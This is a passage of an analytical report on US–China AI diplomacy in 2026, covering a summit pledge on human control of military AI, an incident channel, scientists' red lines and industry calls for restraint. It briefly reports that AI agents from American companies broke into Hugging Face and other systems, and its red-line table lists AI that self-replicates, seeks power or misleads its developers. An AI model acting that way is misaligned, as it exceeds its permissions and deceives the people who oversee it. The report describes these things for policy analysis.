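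Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military use. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *Доналд Тръмп*, adds that Trump favoured wider cooperation on AI, but its account follows the Chinese one closely and doesn't mention weapons either.

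No American text settles the difference. Washington had not published its own account of the summit when Bloomberg reported on it in The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). VOA noted the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained the military pledge.

The Chinese version is compatible with Bessent's but doesn't confirm it. Xi has called for human control of AI since 2023, so he could have repeated his usual position while Bessent heard a specific promise about war. Officials can agree on a written statement quickly when they want to. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". This was easier because the sentence dates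 from 1985 and all three countries had endorsed it before. The lack of a similar sentence on AI suggests that the US and China had not agreed on one, or had not tried.

Bessent's wording also varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would cover the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, which can fire without waiting for approval. Later in the interview, he said only that no major military operation should start without a human involved, and he did not define "major". An officer could satisfy that rule by approving an operation and then letting AI choose every target.

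Chinese diplomats have interpreted human control narrowly. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China called such weapons unacceptable only if they had several extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they start, so a weapon with an off switch might be acceptable. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that is also open to interpretation. Both governments could probably accept Bessent's pledge without changing any weapon they plan to build.

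American plans for military autonomy have continued. Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones, and that two bills from Senator Mark Kelly meant to preserve human accountability in warfare had not passed. Officials in both countries could have applied a written bilateral promise to such programmes.

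Bessent's remark that the matter had "nothing to do with competition" referred to this pledge, not to the chip rule, which is clearly part of the competition. The pledge would be harder to separate from competition if it required the United States to give up a weapon it believed would win a war.

### The November session and the G20

It is unclear whether the new AI dialogue held its own session in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and specialists told VOA they expected talks around that time. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was to discuss how each country saw the risks. The Chinese readout shows that the presidents discussed AI but does not mention a separate meeting of specialists.

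The Korea Times suggested in September that the promised "exchange" might simply be the meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the two governments met the deadline without holding the kind of technical session a working channel needs. Nobody has publicly announced an agreed threshold for reporting incidents or named the offices that would send and receive warnings.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, their fourth meeting of the year. Trade will probably be their most urgent business, since their truce runs out on 10 January. They agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, which could include the AI channel. Exchanging contact details and putting the military pledge in writing, neither of which is on a public agenda, would be small steps, but they would show whether the autumn's promises were serious.

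### What scientists agreed among themselves

Scientists and former officials have gone further than their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held private talks on AI and national security since 2019 and have worked on a shared glossary. In 2023, according to the Financial Times, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts twice in Geneva without announcing it. In such meetings, which diplomats call "track two", participants can explore ideas without committing a government.

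The most specific results came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, who included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines. No government has adopted the list, though official diplomacy has addressed some of the same subjects.

| The scientists' red line: no AI system should | Closest US–China measure by early December 2026 |
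|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval | None |
| Take actions that unduly increase its own power | General statements about human control |
| Substantially help people to build weapons of mass destruction | None specific to AI |
| Carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself | An incident channel, which would report an attack but not forbid it |
| Consistently mislead its developers about whether it could cross these lines | Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices |

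The scientists wanted to restrict what any AI system can do, including companies' products. Trump, Biden and Xi have instead promised that people will keep control of certain military decisions. The official red lines therefore place almost no limits on the companies building frontier AI, even though the summer's incidents began inside those companies.

Later appeals attracted more signatures. At the United Nations in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, no such agreement is in sight. In October 2025, a much larger group that included Yao called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

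The dialogues show that American, European and Chinese experts can agree on fairly specific prohibitions while their countries compete. But the dialogues are poor evidence of what the two governments would accept, because the participants chose to attend out of existing concern about AI and gave up no weapon or commercial lead by signing. Track-two meetings may have helped officials word the Lima statement, but the public record does not show how much.

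### The companies' calls to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for some form of restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just left Anthropic and publicly accused it and other companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for stricter rules on frontier development, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

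ChinaTechNews.com reports that Trump dismissed warnings of an existential threat as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. The outlet is minor and gives few details, but if its account is right, each government at first saw the same appeal as a plot by or for the other. Xiao had predicted this kind of distrust.

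Beijing also had a competitive reason to object, whether or not its officials believed in a race to AGI. Amodei called for cooperation but also warned that China should be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power, and he has long supported tight chip controls. A slowdown on those terms could hold Chinese companies back more than American ones.

The quarrel eased within weeks, and by the end of the month the two governments had agreed on the incident channel. Officials had reportedly been considering AI talks since spring, so the companies should not be credited with that result. The calls also did not produce a limit. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls and auditing, and nothing in the December milestones slows development.

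The warnings continued after Shenzhen. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA reports that Democratic US Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her position is still unusual for an American politician, and it concerns American companies rather than an agreement with China.

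### Did race framing make the difference?

Trump's rhetoric about an AI race hasn't prevented every kind of agreement, but it may still obstruct the more demanding ones. In September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But he has also complained that regulation could destroy trillions of dollars of value, and that objection would remain even if he stopped talking about a race.

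The record fits the sorting explanation better, because governments have accepted only measures that don't slow AI development. But sorting doesn't explain why even these measures have taken so long to agree on. The promise of an incident channel came 34 months after the California summit. In that time, complaints about chips and misuse took up much of the Geneva meeting, a new US president took office, and the two countries spent months in a trade war. These obstacles have more to do with general distrust than with fear of losing a race to AGI.

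The four months between the Beijing and Washington summits are the most informative part of the record. Trump and Xi led their governments throughout, and the race language hardly changed. The American text from May did not mention AI, but the September text included a dialogue and an incident channel. Between the two summits, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other intrusions by American models became public.

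The simplest explanation for why the two governments chose an incident channel is that the incidents gave officials concrete cases that neither side wanted repeated across the Pacific. This supports the mirror view, in which agreements follow interests more than language. But the evidence is only a before-and-after comparison, and the reported plans for talks in spring show that the idea predated the incidents. The incidents may have made an existing proposal urgent, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the hotline.

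Another explanation is that Beijing was protecting its trade interests, and a vague promise on AI was an easy way to keep a summit friendly. Bessent and He Lifeng handled AI alongside tariffs, which gave Beijing strong reasons to seem cooperative. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that China wanted to extend the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. In November, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and saw Trump as its best option.

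Trade alone can't explain why the American text from the Beijing summit contained no AI commitment, since the summit produced a long list of commercial deals. But trade helps explain China's behavior in November, when it received Trump warmly three days after the chip rule and repeated its call for AI cooperation while threatening countermeasures. Xi's September remark about not guarding against each other suggests that Beijing connects the AI dialogue with chips, which it would have little reason to do if it saw the dialogue only as a safety measure.

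The next few months may help distinguish between these explanations. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that the fallout from a recent scandal at Nvidia could still cause a major escalation over technology. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January, the same month the truce expires. If the truce collapses but technical staff keep exchanging warnings about stray AI agents, that will show the channel is more than a gesture of goodwill. If Beijing stops answering, as it has with military calls, the problem may be how the two governments handle any dispute rather than how they talk about AI.
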